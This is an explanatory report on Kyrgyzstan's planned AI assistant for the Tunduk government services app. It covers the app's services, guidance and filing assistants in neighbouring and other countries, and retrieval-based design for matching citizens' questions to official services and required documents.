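# Kyrgyzstan's planned AI assistant in the Tunduk government services app

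## The announcement and the Tunduk app

In November 2026, Kyzmat, a state institution in Kyrgyzstan, announced an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant for Tunduk, the country's mobile app for government services and digital documents. Citizens will be able to ask it which services are available and which documents they need. Kyzmat also plans assistants for other sectors.

The assistant, as announced, has a narrow job. It is supposed to tell people what to apply for and what to bring when, for example, they have lost a passport or inherited a flat. Little about its design is public, so most of the evidence about how it might work comes from the Tunduk app and from similar systems in Kyrgyzstan and neighbouring Kazakhstan.

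### What people use the app for

A tunduk is the wooden ring at the top of a yurt, where the roof poles meet. The Kyrgyz state uses the name for a mobile app, a system that passes records between agencies, and a company, so a news report about "Tunduk" may be about any of the three.

Much of what citizens see in the Tunduk app consists of certificates, official papers that one office issues because another requires them. The Ministry of Digital Development added certificates of a child's registered address and of whether a child owns real estate, according to 24.kg's *Two new services available in Tunduk mobile app*. Parents select the certificate, then the child. Another update added medical certificates from a psychiatrist and from a narcologist (a doctor who treats addiction). According to 24.kg's *New digital certificates now available in Tunduk app*, the ministry counts the criminal-record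 certificate, already in the app, among the most popular.

Other services go well beyond city paperwork. *Tunduk (Түндүк)*, a profile of the system by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists a service that shows whether a citizen has registered livestock and gives details of the identified animals. It also lists extracts from the real estate register, the history of rights to a property, and state registration of property rights and encumbrances, such as a mortgage. The assistant is meant to help people choose between services like these. A person selling a house may need an extract, a history of rights or a new registration, and the names of the services don't make the choice obvious to a first-time seller.

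Citizens can also use the app to apply to exchange a 2020-model general civil passport, according to a Kyzmat announcement reported by Маркова in *Now you can replace your passport online*. They can apply when the passport expires, if it is damaged or lost, if their personal data changes, or if they simply want a new one. Production takes 18 working days. Applicants can change the Latin spelling of their names on the form.

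In July 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office gave all users of the app a free channel for reporting corruption, according to K-News' *Генпрокуратура КР* (2026). From the same month, citizens could also use the app to write to President Sadyr Japarov from their phones, according to the newspaper Вечерний Бишкек's *В Кыргызстане запустили прямую цифровую связь с президентом через "Тундук"* (2026). An assistant that covers the whole app would have to recognise when a user's question is a complaint that belongs in one of these channels. For example, "why has the office refused my papers?" could be a request for information or a complaint.

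Citizens can also use Tunduk to log in to services outside the app. Deputy justice minister Kuban Kazakov says in Kabar's *E-notariat* that they log in to online notary services, which run over video call, through the state's Unified Identification System and Tunduk. They can use these services to consent to a child's travel abroad or sign a power of attorney for customs clearance.

In 2025 a presidential decree made the app mandatory for many people. Offices in Bishkek and Osh, the two largest cities, were to stop issuing paper certificates from 14 April wherever the app could supply the same information, and the rest of the country was to follow on 1 May. Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan will start the transition to digitalisation of public services* (2025) lists people over 50, socially vulnerable citizens and some foreigners as exempt. The people required to use the app are therefore mostly younger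 and probably manage menus well enough, while those who would gain most from asking the assistant a question in their own words are more likely to be exempt and may never open the app, because they can still go to a counter.

### How much people use it

The minister of digital development, Azamat Zhamankulov, told a press conference that the app had provided about 9 million digital services since its launch. Bishkek and Osh have the most users, he added in the same briefing, which 24.kg's *Documents issued through Tunduk may be recognized in EAEU countries* covered. (The EAEU is the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia and Kazakhstan.)

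The nine million figure counts transactions over the app's whole life, which is little more than one per inhabitant in a country of roughly seven million people. One person who downloads ten certificates adds ten to the count, so it shows neither how many people use the app nor how many different services it offers. The number of different services matters more for the assistant, because each service needs its own correct description of who may apply and with which documents.

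Zhamankulov also announced a focus group to re-engineer the app for efficiency and cybersecurity. If that work changes the menus or application forms, the assistant's directions will have to change the same day.

### The data exchange, the company and the service centres

The app relies on a data exchange, also called Tunduk, through which agencies pass records to one another. The exchange runs on X-Road, software that Estonia developed for its own registers. Each agency keeps its own database, and there is no central store of everybody's data. When one agency needs a record from another, its server sends a signed request. The other agency's server checks whether the requester has permission for that kind of record and, if so, returns it, and both sides keep a log. In an account of AI in the Kyrgyz state, Akchabar reports that the government is modernising the exchange and also operates its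 own cloud platform, G-Cloud.

A major design question is whether the assistant will use the exchange. It needs only the rules to explain which documents a passport application requires. To tell a user that her passport expires in March, it would need her record, as well as a legal basis, a permission and a log entry for accessing it. The Digital Code, a law signed on 31 July 2025, governs the digital sphere, including AI.

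The third Tunduk is a company, Tunduk OJSC (an open joint-stock company). K-News reported that it launched the corruption-reporting service with the Prosecutor General's Office and a state institution under that office. According to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan to launch unified digital application for tourists*, the company will also build the digital infrastructure for Tunduk Travel, a planned app for tourists, and be its technical operator. In both projects, another public body is responsible for the subject matter and the company supplies the technology. Work on the assistant may well be split the same way, though that is a guess based on these two projects.

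Citizens can also apply for government services in person at public service centres. Parents had to visit one for a child's registration certificate before it moved into the app, according to 24.kg. Clerks at the centres listen to people's muddled accounts of their situations, work out which service they need and point out missing documents. An app that replaces the visit removes the queue, but it also removes that conversation. The planned assistant is, in effect, an attempt to restore it, and the clerks' knowledge of what people typically get wrong would be about the best material its builders could have.

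### Kyzmat and the ministry

*Kyzmat* is the Kyrgyz word for "service". In the passport announcement, a press release, the institution told the public about a service in the app, its processing time and the grounds for applying. The assistant is to provide this kind of information in conversation, among other things.

"State institution" is a legal form commonly used for bodies that do practical work for a parent body. The institution that helped to launch the corruption channel is under the Prosecutor General's Office, and the one that handles the tax service's software is under the State Tax Service. The parent body matters a good deal for an assistant that answers questions about many agencies' services. If the land agency changed a fee without updating its description, an institution backed by the presidency or the cabinet could insist on a correction, while one at the land agency's level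 could only ask for it.

The Ministry of Digital Development has been responsible for digital policy. Kabar's *Kyrgyzstan to develop Tunduk Travel app* (2026) reports that officials signed the concept and technical specifications for Tunduk Travel at the ministry on 29 January 2026. The ministry also announced the new certificates in the app, while Kyzmat announced the passport service. This division matters to citizens only when the assistant gives a wrong answer and somebody has to decide who is responsible, since the agency wrote the rule, Kyzmat promised the assistant, and a third party may have built it.

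### Earlier assistants and promises

Before Kyzmat's plan, Kyrgyzstan's digitalisation minister described to an international forum a chatbot that would process citizens' requests, answer frequently asked questions and route people to the right service. It was also to connect to social media and public service websites, according to *Digitalization Minister on Kyrgyzstan's Key Achievements in AI Implementation*, from Uzbekistan's national news agency, UzA. As described, the new assistant would do a similar job. The visible difference is that it will be inside an app where citizens can also act on what they have just read.

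The head of the cabinet, Adylbek Kasymaliev, backed the use of AI in government, promising a national AI strategy and speaking of integrating AI into government processes "systematically and on a large-scale", according to 24.kg's *Adylbek Kasymaliev Our goal is to integrate AI into government processes*. Much of the AI that the Kyrgyz state already uses is for officials rather than the public. Akchabar reports that tax officials use it to detect fraudulent transactions and draw up risk profiles of taxpayers, and customs officials use it to extract data from documents and classify goods. Officials see these systems' mistakes first and may catch them, whereas a public assistant's mistakes would go straight to citizens, who are less able to spot them because they asked without knowing the answer.

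Some public-facing AI systems already exist. The tax service launched its assistant, AiSalyk, in September 2025 (Kutueva, 2025, *Tax Service launches AI-powered virtual assistant Aisalyk*). The Ministry of Justice has a legal-help portal, Jardam.kg, that uses AI and works in Kyrgyz and Russian. Akzhol Kalybekov, the head of the Legal Aid Service, said it offers ready-made answers and document templates on common problems such as alimony, benefits, labour disputes and land (Kabar, 2026, *AI consultant helps Kyrgyz citizens resolve legal issues*).

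Jardam.kg is perhaps the more instructive of the two for Tunduk, because its users describe a situation ("my former husband has stopped paying") without knowing the name of the procedure. Many questions about government services start the same way. Ready-made answers suit such questions fairly well when the situation is common.

### Language models, guidance and filing

The Tunduk assistant will presumably use a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions asked in ordinary language. Developers split the text into short pieces, have the model predict each next piece, and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the right piece more likely. They then train it further on sample conversations so that it replies to questions. The model produces its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the question and the reply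 so far.

That procedure does not include looking up a regulation. If a user asks how long a Kyrgyz passport takes, a model on its own may answer "18 working days" because its training text contained that figure, or "ten" because ten is common in other countries, and both answers will read equally well. With older chatbots, staff wrote every answer in advance, so the answers stayed correct as long as staff maintained them, but a question in unexpected words got a useless reply or none. A language model can handle unexpected wording, but its builders have to make sure that the content comes from the official texts.

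Even an assistant that answers correctly may be limited to guidance, explaining services and required documents without applying for them. Kazakhstan has had an assistant of this kind since August 2025 in its eGov Mobile app, which has more than 11 million users. The chat assistant sits beside the search bar and explains public services in plain language. The same update made the search return real-life situations alongside services, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). A menu entry such as "birth of a child" can make a service easier to find.

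A filing assistant also prepares or submits the application. For example, a woman who has married and changed her surname might need a new passport for a flight in three weeks. A guidance assistant would identify the service (exchange of a passport after a change of personal data), list the documents and warn her that the passport takes 18 working days, which is more than three weeks. She would then fill in the form herself. A filing assistant would open the form, select the reason for the exchange, enter the new surname and propose a spelling in Latin letters. If she approved the spelling without looking closely and it didn't match her ticket, she would have a problem at the airport even though her passport was valid.

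Based on Kyzmat's description, the Tunduk assistant is the first kind. But the app already accepts passport applications, so the assistant would be giving directions in the same app where users can apply.

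## Choosing what the assistant does: give directions or file the application

The government has to build far more to support an assistant that files applications than one that gives directions, and a wrong reply from each does a different kind of damage. The two can still look identical on a phone, where the user types "I need to register my address" and gets a reply.

### What each kind needs

Kyzmat needs only public texts to build a guidance assistant. The main ones are the official service descriptions, which state who may use a service, what documents and fee it requires, what the time limit is and where to apply.

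Users will give the assistant personal information even if nobody asks for it. On America.gov, a US government chatbot, people can upload a PDF from the federal government and ask questions about it, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Such a PDF may well contain a name, an address and a benefit amount. Tunduk users will probably paste passport numbers into the chat too.

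A filing assistant also needs proof of the user's identity, access to her records, her consent, and a way to undo errors.

Citizens of Kazakhstan prove their identity with digital signatures. Each citizen has a secret key, which is a very long number, and software combines it with the application to compute a signature. The agency checks the signature against a matching public key to confirm that the application came from someone with the secret key and hasn't been altered since it was signed. Citizens can get their keys in the eGov Mobile app and tie them to a four-digit PIN or to the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, according to the NCA of the RoK's *Obtainment of digital signature keys via eGov Mobile app*. Signing then takes a second or so. This is convenient, but when an assistant has filled in the form, the citizen may sign it by glancing at the camera, without checking the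 answers.

Access to records saves the most typing. Kazakhstan's eGov Mobile fills in personal data from the user's profile, according to its App Store description. Kazakh agencies can also build assistants on a national AI platform that runs inside the government's closed network. Мун (2026) writes in *DIGITAL QAZAQSTAN* that more than 120 state databases are connected to it. Мун runs Q.AI, a company that builds government systems. A Kyrgyz filing assistant would presumably get its records through the Tunduk data exchange.

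eGov Mobile shows users a history of the permissions they have given, according to eGov.kz. They can also see who has requested their data and withdraw permission with one tap, according to *Поручения Президента по цифровизации* (2026), an official review on primeminister.kz. Withdrawing permission stops future access but doesn't recall an application already sent to an agency.

Undoing errors is probably the hardest of the four to arrange, because it depends on the agency that receives the application. Someone there needs the authority to cancel the application and refund the fee. Staff also need a log of what the user typed, what the assistant entered and what the user approved, or they can't work out whose mistake it was. When Kazakh ministers reported on their assistant in August and October 2026, they discussed coverage and speed but not how a citizen can withdraw an incorrect application.

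### What the citizen gains and risks

Suppose a man inherits a flat. A good guidance assistant saves him a wasted morning by telling him which office to approach first and which papers to bring, but he still has to fill in the forms. If the assistant leaves a document off the list, a clerk notices and tells him what is missing, and he has to make an extra trip.

That safety net fails when the assistant wrongly tells a widow that she isn't entitled to a benefit. She doesn't apply, so no clerk sees her papers, and she has no reason to complain because she believes the answer. It also fails when the assistant gives someone a wrong deadline and they find out too late. I expect these errors to be the most serious ones a guidance assistant makes, and usage statistics won't reveal them.

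A filing assistant also fills in the form for the citizen, which most helps people who find forms hardest. But if it makes an error, the agency receives that error under her valid signature, and it looks like her own statement. The harm depends on the service. A second copy of a residence certificate does no harm. If her surname is misspelt in a passport, she has to apply again and wait another 18 working days. If the wrong name goes into the property register, she may have to go to court to get it removed.

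*AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (Pokidaev, 2026) similarly distinguishes a chatbot that suggests the wrong service from an algorithm that misjudges whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Under Kazakhstan's plans for social assistance, a citizen will submit one application, software will collect the supporting information and draft a decision, and a local government body will make the final decision. That protects people only if officials read the drafts carefully, which is harder to keep doing when most of the drafts are right.

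Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, started with a harmless task, issuing income certificates on the government portal. In May 2026 it came to the mobile app, where people can get residency certificates and pay traffic fines in the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

Copying Ukraine would help Kyrgyzstan less than it seems. Certificates are the safest thing for an assistant to file, but Tunduk users already get them with a few taps, so the assistant would save them little effort. Passport exchanges and property registrations take real effort, but mistakes in them do the most harm. For certificates, an assistant that gives directions and links to the right screen would provide nearly all the benefit of one that files the application.

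### Kazakhstan: from answers to applications

Kazakhstan has tried both kinds. eGov AI, the guidance assistant it added to eGov Mobile in August 2025, could also send users straight to the relevant service. The same update included life situations, such as replacing lost documents or getting a driving licence, each with a short survey. According to eGov.kz, users who answer the survey get a personal list of steps, and can retake it if the proposed solution doesn't work. Such a survey can run without a language model, which removes the risk of a made-up fee.

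According to the official review, eGov AI gave more than two million answers in the first quarter of 2026. In August the total was, according to Мун, more than two million requests from over 850,000 users, so the earlier figure was more likely a running total than a count for one quarter. By the spring, according to primeminister.kz, the assistant could also prepare documents, so it had already begun to move from answering questions toward filing applications.

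In January 2026 Kazakhstan's government began testing AlemGPT, a platform where people get services through conversation instead of going through dozens of separate sections and sites, according to El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026). In April it launched eGov GPT, an assistant that files applications.

A user of eGov GPT describes a situation, such as "My child is starting school this year." The assistant then identifies the service needed, prepares the application, guides it through the government's systems and gives the user the result, according to *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (Abuova, 2026). *Незримый ассистент* (Тастанова, 2026) reports the minister's comparison with the earlier process, in which citizens had to find out for themselves which agency to approach, which form to fill in and which certificates to collect.

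The school example also shows how much a filing assistant depends on the systems underneath it. The government had rebuilt the service for enrolling children in first grade on QazTech, its common platform for digital services. primeminister.kz's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform* reports that the rebuilt service ran for more than a month without a failure and processed more than 365,000 applications. If an enrolment system crashes, a filing assistant can't enrol anybody, however well it understands the parent, but a guidance assistant could still tell the parent what to bring.

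### How far eGov GPT has got

On 11 August 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, told a government meeting that eGov GPT handled 50 of the most popular services. These made up about 30% of citizens' applications, and he planned to reach 70% by the end of the year. Abuova adds that the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, told the ministry and other agencies to raise the number of services to 150 by then. The country has about 1,300 public services, by Мун's count, so the 50 are less than 4% of them.

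Later that month the first vice minister, Rostislav Konyashkin, said that the top ten services accounted for 79–80% of all traffic, according to Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. If ten services make up four fifths of demand, the 50 most popular can't make up less than a third of it. The two officials were presumably counting different things; perhaps one counted visits and the other applications. It is hard to tell what reaching 70% would mean for citizens without knowing what each official counted.

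Progress since August has been slow. In early October Madiyev gave the number of services as 51 and still promised 150 by the end of the year, which he said would cover 80% of traffic, according to Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026). On 30 November Ahn (2026), in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian Before Taking It Abroad*, an opinion piece, still put it at about 50. To meet the target, the ministry would have to add roughly a hundred services in December, after adding about one in the previous four months. (Birbayeva reports a plan for at least *another* 150, which would make the gap wider still.)

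The most likely reason is that each new service needs its own connection to forms, records and signatures, and the agency responsible for it has to cooperate. Guidance is much quicker to extend because a new service mostly requires checking and adding another text. Kyzmat could plausibly cover every service in the Tunduk app with guidance in the time it would take to connect a few dozen for filing.

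Citizens used eGov GPT more than 150,000 times in its first four months, though one person may account for several of those uses. The number of services people received through the chat is a more useful measure, and Birbayeva reported about 20,000 in late August. If the two figures cover about the same period, around one use in seven or eight ended with a service. The rest may have been questions, people trying out the assistant, or failed applications, which would call for different remedies.

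Even 20,000 services is a small number for Kazakhstan. Citizens received more than 51.5 million services online in 2025, almost half of them through eGov Mobile, according to gov.kz's *2025 results*. That is about 17 million in an average four months, so eGov GPT delivered roughly a tenth of one per cent of the usual volume. It was new and covered few services, and its use may grow quickly. But for now, there is much stronger evidence that people want to ask a government assistant questions than that they want it to apply for services for them.

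### Serbia and the other governments that started with answers

Serbia's eUprava app is the closest match to the Kyrgyz plan. In November 2026 the country's Office for Information Technologies and eGovernment said the app's assistant was in its first phase. It gives basic information about available services, required documents and how to apply, and directs users to the service they want. The office plans to let users start administrative procedures through the assistant later, according to Serbian News Media's *Digitalni asistent u aplikaciji eUprava dobija nove funkcije* (2026). Kyzmat has also promised an assistant that covers services and documents inside an existing government app.

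Serbian media reported on the same day that people could book appointments for passports and identity cards with a digital assistant. Booking falls between giving guidance and filing an application. The assistant acts for the citizen, but if it picks the wrong day, she can cancel and choose another, and no official record has changed. Appointments are therefore among the safest actions for a government to try before it trusts an assistant with applications. Booking them also addresses a real problem, since a free slot can be harder to find than the right form.

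The United States made the same choice on a much larger scale. President Donald Trump unveiled America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws its answers on benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources, and cites them. At launch it could explain what an application required but couldn't submit one, process a form or handle a renewal, according to The News International. Citations matter a lot in a guidance assistant because users can open the official page and check the fee before they travel.

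Trump said the US chatbot site would eventually handle tasks such as passport applications and access to health and retirement benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026). He also signed an order directing agencies to integrate their websites with it. Kyzmat may need similar backing even if it only gives directions.

Other governments have been cautious too. The UK launched GOV.UK Chat inside its government app in May 2026 to answer questions (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August, and the agencies behind it said it would not replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). South Korea plans to launch a free public AI service on 15 December 2026,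 with a chatbot that helps with taxes and government certificates (Dunya News, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on December 15, minister says*, 2026).

### What Kyrgyzstan has chosen, and what filing would add

Kyzmat has announced a guidance assistant, and the expansion it plans is to other sectors, not to filing.

If Kyzmat later wanted the assistant to file applications, it could build on what the Tunduk app already does. The app accepts passport applications, and citizens log in to online notary services through it, so the state has some way of establishing who they are. For each service, Kyzmat would still need permission to fetch records through the data exchange, and the user's consent where the law requires it. The receiving agency would have to agree to a procedure for cancelling mistaken applications. Someone would also have to design the approval step so that people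 read what they are signing, for instance by showing the Latin spelling of a surname alone on the screen, in large letters, before the passport form is submitted.

A simpler step would give citizens part of the same benefit. After explaining a passport exchange, the assistant could open the existing form with the reason for the exchange already selected and let the user fill in the rest. This would require no records. If the assistant selected the wrong reason, the user would have a fair chance of noticing while completing the form.

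Governments can also remove the need to ask about documents. *How Digital Public Services Are Changing Daily Life in Central Asia* (Olzhbaekova, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan no longer requires citizens to supply more than 70 types of certificates and documents, because agencies now request them from each other. Kazakhstan goes further by offering 45 "proactive" services to people before they apply. Мун counts 8.7 million services delivered this way, hundreds of times as many as eGov GPT had delivered by late August. If Kyzmat records which documents people ask about most, that record will help identify which ones are worth abolishing.

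### People who don't use the app

An assistant inside the Tunduk app doesn't directly help people who never open it. The older and socially vulnerable citizens who are exempt from using the app can still go to a public service centre. The quality of service they get there depends on what the government does with the centres once most other people have stopped coming.

Applications at Kazakhstan's service centres have fallen by 30%. The government attributes this to popular services moving online, such as vehicle and residence registration, according to primeminister.kz. eGov GPT can't have contributed much, because it had delivered so few services. The government is now converting centres into digital offices, where self-service terminals with eGov GPT take up 70% of the floor and consultants work in another 20%. The first opened in Zhezkazgan in June 2026, and nine were operating by 17 November,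 according to Ahn. Visitors will be able to apply for an identity card at a terminal and collect it from a parcel locker, even at the weekend.

The lockers are a clear improvement for someone with a job and a smartphone. People who still come because they can't manage the app may find a terminal no easier, and they will need the consultants more than the average visitor did. Pokidaev notes that the government has not said what will happen to staffing at the centres. Some services are already no longer offered at a counter. Labour migrants in Kazakhstan have had to apply for work permits online since 13 April 2026, according to eGov.kz's *Portal's news* (2026), and a newly arrived worker with weak Russian and an old phone may struggle to use the website.

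Kyrgyzstan could help these people without building anything extra by giving the same assistant to clerks at the public service centres. A woman without a smartphone would explain her problem to a clerk, who would ask the assistant, check the answer against experience and print the list of documents she needs. Clerks would also catch wrong answers before users at home relied on them.

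## Turning a question into a service and a list of documents

A mother needs proof that her eight-year-old son owns no real estate. She opens the Tunduk app and asks for "a certificate for my child about the flat". Two certificates in the app fit that request. One confirms the child's registered address, and the other confirms whether he owns property. The assistant has to direct her to the second and tell her what it costs and which documents she needs.

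Kyzmat hasn't published how its assistant will match a question to a service and the documents it requires. But researchers have described comparable systems in detail, and some of the official texts a Kyrgyz assistant would have to work from are public.

### From the mother's question to the certificate

The assistant first has to recognise what she needs. The word "registered" is ambiguous, because the state registers both a child's address and the ownership of a flat. If the assistant guesses wrong, she downloads the residence certificate and takes it to an office that wanted proof about property, which sends her home. Asking who wants the certificate would probably settle it, since a school is likely to want the address and a housing programme the proof about property.

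Some users never answer such questions. In *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, Cruz Degante (2026) describes an assistant he designed and evaluated for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, covering 1,143 procedures. It answers, asks the user to choose from a menu, or declines. In 30 live conversations where it asked, 16 people never replied, and the other 14 all reached a procedure. On his test questions, though, the right procedure was at the top of the menu in 70 of 76 cases. Kyzmat could therefore show the more likely certificate straight away, with the other one underneath, and probably lose fewer people.

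The Tunduk assistant needs certain facts to answer a question. In *TRACE*, Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026) built an assistant that recommends food pantries in Kansas and asks for a postcode, city or county if the user hasn't given one. For the property certificate, the Tunduk assistant needs the user's relationship to the child. A parent can use the app, but a grandmother who is raising the boy while his parents work in Russia may not be able to, and she would need a document proving that she can act for him.

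Next the assistant has to find the service description. The state land agency wrote the one for this certificate in 2025 under the title "Issuing real estate data", and it doesn't mention children. It covers 12 products, including copies of maps and data from satellite stations, so the assistant also has to pick the right product. The mother wants the countrywide certificate that a person has no real estate. There is also a local version, based on one office's records, which isn't on the list of documents available online.

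The assistant then applies the conditions and lists the documents. At a counter, an applicant needs a completed form, a payment receipt and an identity document. A representative also needs proof of authority, which for a mother is presumably the birth certificate. Staff have five minutes to accept the papers, ten to produce the countrywide certificate and five to hand it over.

The process is simpler in the app. She selects the certificate, specifies the child and pays 170 som (about two US dollars) through MegaPay or MBank, according to 24.kg. That was the fee when the ministry added the service, and the agency may have changed it since.

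The land agency's description covers the counter and the state's web portals but leaves out the mobile app. An assistant that relied on it alone would give the mother a paper form for something she can do on her phone, even though its answer would match an official text in every detail. Kyzmat will have to add the app steps itself for each service.

The answer should also show its source. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) requires a system that answers questions about Greek government decisions to cite the unique codes of the decisions behind each answer. The Kyrgyz assistant could similarly cite a service's number in the Unified Register of State Services, the official list of what agencies offer. The property certificate, for example, is listed under chapter 6, item 39.

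Last, the assistant opens the right screen or hands the user over to staff. It should hand over the grandmother, because a language model shouldn't judge whether her papers prove guardianship. It should also hand over users who ask about other authorities' services. In Tlaxcala, the assistant declined 48 of 380 live questions, and auditors found that 44 of those concerned federal or municipal matters. Kyrgyz municipal services have a separate register, so Tunduk users will probably ask about services that the state register doesn't cover.

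### How retrieval finds the text

Retrieval means finding the relevant official texts first and having the language model answer from them. The assistant on Portugal's gov.pt portal, open to the public since January 2025, works this way. It searches the portal's pages, which cover more than 2,300 services, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026).

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the official texts into passages, and a model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector. In Tlaxcala each vector has 1,024 numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the vector for "my son has no flat" should be close to the one for "certificate of absence of real estate", even though the two phrases share hardly any words.

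The program also converts each question into a vector and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The program then gives the language model the question, the few passages that match it best, and an instruction to answer only from those passages.

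Cruz Degante adds a keyword search, which is better at finding exact names. Each text gets a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each search, and the system adds the two scores. A text that comes third in both searches (0.0317) beats one that comes first in one and tenth in the other (0.0307). A second, slower model then processes the question together with each of the top texts and reorders them.

The biggest improvement in his tests came from a much cruder method, which gave candidates extra points, mainly for matching the procedure's title. The right one then came first for 109 of 130 questions, up from 47. This method would work poorly for a service called "Issuing real estate data", because parents are unlikely to type that. Kyzmat could fix this by adding a few everyday names to each description, such as "proof that my child has no flat", in both Kyrgyz and Russian.

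Irrelevant words can also skew the search results. In Tlaxcala, "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark" tended to bring up welfare programmes. "My child" could easily do the same in Kyrgyzstan, because the labour ministry describes a monthly benefit for needy families with children under 16, while the land agency's text doesn't mention children. Cruz Degante's solution was to delete such introductions from the start of questions about services open to everyone. It worked on all five pairs of test questions written that way, but when the personal detail came in the middle of the sentence, the results stayed the same in only six of ten pairs. Deleting "my child" wouldn't help the mother anyway, because the app needs the detail that the certificate is for a child.

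How a program splits the texts also matters. In the land agency's description, the section on time limits lists three groups of documents, each followed by its time limit. If the program cuts between a group and its limit, one passage will contain "no more than 8 working hours" with nothing to show that this applies to copies of case files. Cruz Degante avoids this problem by storing each procedure whole, as one record with eleven fields, including cost, requirements, response time and address. Kyzmat could do the same for a few hundred or even a few thousand services.

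### Why a model invents a fee

A language model picks each piece of its answer by probability, so after "the fee is" it might write 170, 100 or 200. A fluent answer that the official texts don't support is often called a hallucination. Retrieval makes the right figure much more likely because the model's input then includes the text that states it.

The service description for the mother's certificate doesn't include the price. It states only that there is a fee, which the agency sets by a separate order. Even with the correct official text, the model might well make up a plausible price.

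Tlaxcala's assistant has a check for this. After the model writes an answer, an ordinary program extracts every sum of money and looks for it in the record. If a sum isn't there, the program discards the answer and shows the official record instead. It caught all 40 false figures that Cruz Degante planted. With the Kyrgyz description as it stands, the check would block any fee, including the right one, so the mother would get a safe answer that leaves out the price. The check also can't detect a real figure attached to the wrong item, or a search that fetched the wrong procedure.

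Better retrieval reduces invented answers more than a better model does, at least when the answers come from a directory. Hasan and colleagues tested 16 language models on 1,000 made-up questions about food pantries. They compared text search alone with text search that first filtered the pantries by location and opening hours. With the filter, the average share of answers recommending a pantry that wasn't in the directory fell from 10.54% to 2.12%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, recommended unlisted pantries in 3.22% of its answers with the filter, while GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, did so in 5.71% without it.

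Filtering pantries is easier than filtering certificates, since a town or an opening hour either matches or doesn't. But Kyzmat can filter in a similar way if the record for each certificate includes whether it concerns an address or property, and whether a parent can order it for a child in the app. The program can then rule out most wrong candidates before the model writes anything.

### When a decision tree is better

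A decision tree is a fixed series of questions that staff write in advance, with each answer leading to another question or a result. The mother might only need to answer whether her request is about an address or property, and whether it is for her or her child. Like the life-situation surveys in Kazakhstan's app, such a tree can't make up a fee, and staff can check every path through it.

The land agency's procedure for staff already includes a flow chart. The clerk checks the applicant's identity, then the authority of any representative, then the papers, and either issues the document or refuses and gives reasons. Kyzmat could turn charts like this into questions for citizens without much trouble.

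A tree only covers situations its writers anticipated, and somebody has to write one for every service. Kazakhstan's 1414 voice robot gives document lists for a fixed set of services, including passports, driving licences and residence registration, according to gov4c.kz. That is sensible for a phone line where most callers want the same few things, but it doesn't help someone whose problem isn't on the list. In Tlaxcala, 964 of 1,143 procedures had no recorded visits, and it would be hard to justify writing a tree for each of those.

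The third option is to let the model answer from memory, without retrieving any official text. This is fine for explaining what an encumbrance is or putting an official sentence into plain words, but it is a poor choice for fees, deadlines and lists of documents, because those can change after the model is trained.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which retrieval interprets the user's wording and finds the service, a tree applies strict conditions such as who may act for a child, and a template prints the documents and the fee straight from the record. Cruz Degante's assistant went a long way in this direction. It handled 340 of the 380 live questions with ready-made records, menus and refusals, and had the language model write answers to only 40. The median wait for a written answer was 20 seconds on a server without graphics processors, against less than half a second for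 a direct ready-made one.

He also tried having a language model add official vocabulary to unclear questions before the search. The assistant then found the right procedure slightly more often, but it correctly declined only 41 of 70 questions it couldn't answer, down from 48, because a vague complaint in official language looks like a request for a real service.

### Who keeps the texts correct

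The answer about the boy's certificate depends on at least four documents. The first is the state register, which the Cabinet of Ministers approves. FAOLEX's *Law No. 139 "On state and municipal services"* (2014) summarises the 2014 law that governs how the state draws up its registers and service descriptions. The National Statistical Committee's 2025 procedure for one of its own services cites Cabinet Resolution No. 304 of 12 June 2024 as the current basis for the state register. The second and third documents are the service description and the staff procedure, both from the land agency. The fourth is the price list, which the agency issues but has to agree with the antimonopoly authority.

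A fee can therefore change while the service description stays the same. This happened with the State Expertise Department, which reviews construction projects. According to mts.kg, the antimonopoly service agreed to a new price list and cancelled the previous document, dated 16 May 2025. The department then had to approve and publish the new list. If the land agency's prices change in the same way, someone at Kyzmat has to notice and update the record, or the assistant will keep quoting 170 som.

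A simpler way to keep this particular fee right is to take it from the Tunduk app's payment system, which must already have the current amount because the app charges the parent. The assistant would then always quote what the parent is about to pay.

Changes to the register can come with some warning. In one set of amendments, the Cabinet made several paid services free, added new ones and cancelled other entries, effective 15 days after adoption, according to 24.kg's *Some public services become free as Cabinet amends unified register*. Kyzmat could use that time to prepare the new version and schedule it to replace the old one on the day the changes take effect.

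Rules change outside the register as well. Children under 16 no longer need a registered address to get a general civil passport, according to mts.kg's *Simplified Rules for Passport Issuance and Citizen Registration*. An assistant still using the old rule would tell parents to register the child's address first, and they would have no reason to doubt it.

Agencies have to review their service descriptions only once every three years, which is far too infrequent for an assistant. Cruz Degante's system stores finished answers for up to 14 days and links each one to a digital fingerprint of the record behind it. If anyone edits the record, the fingerprint changes and the system drops the old answer. This works only if somebody edits the record, so every service needs a named person at the agency who has to tell Kyzmat about a change before it takes effect.

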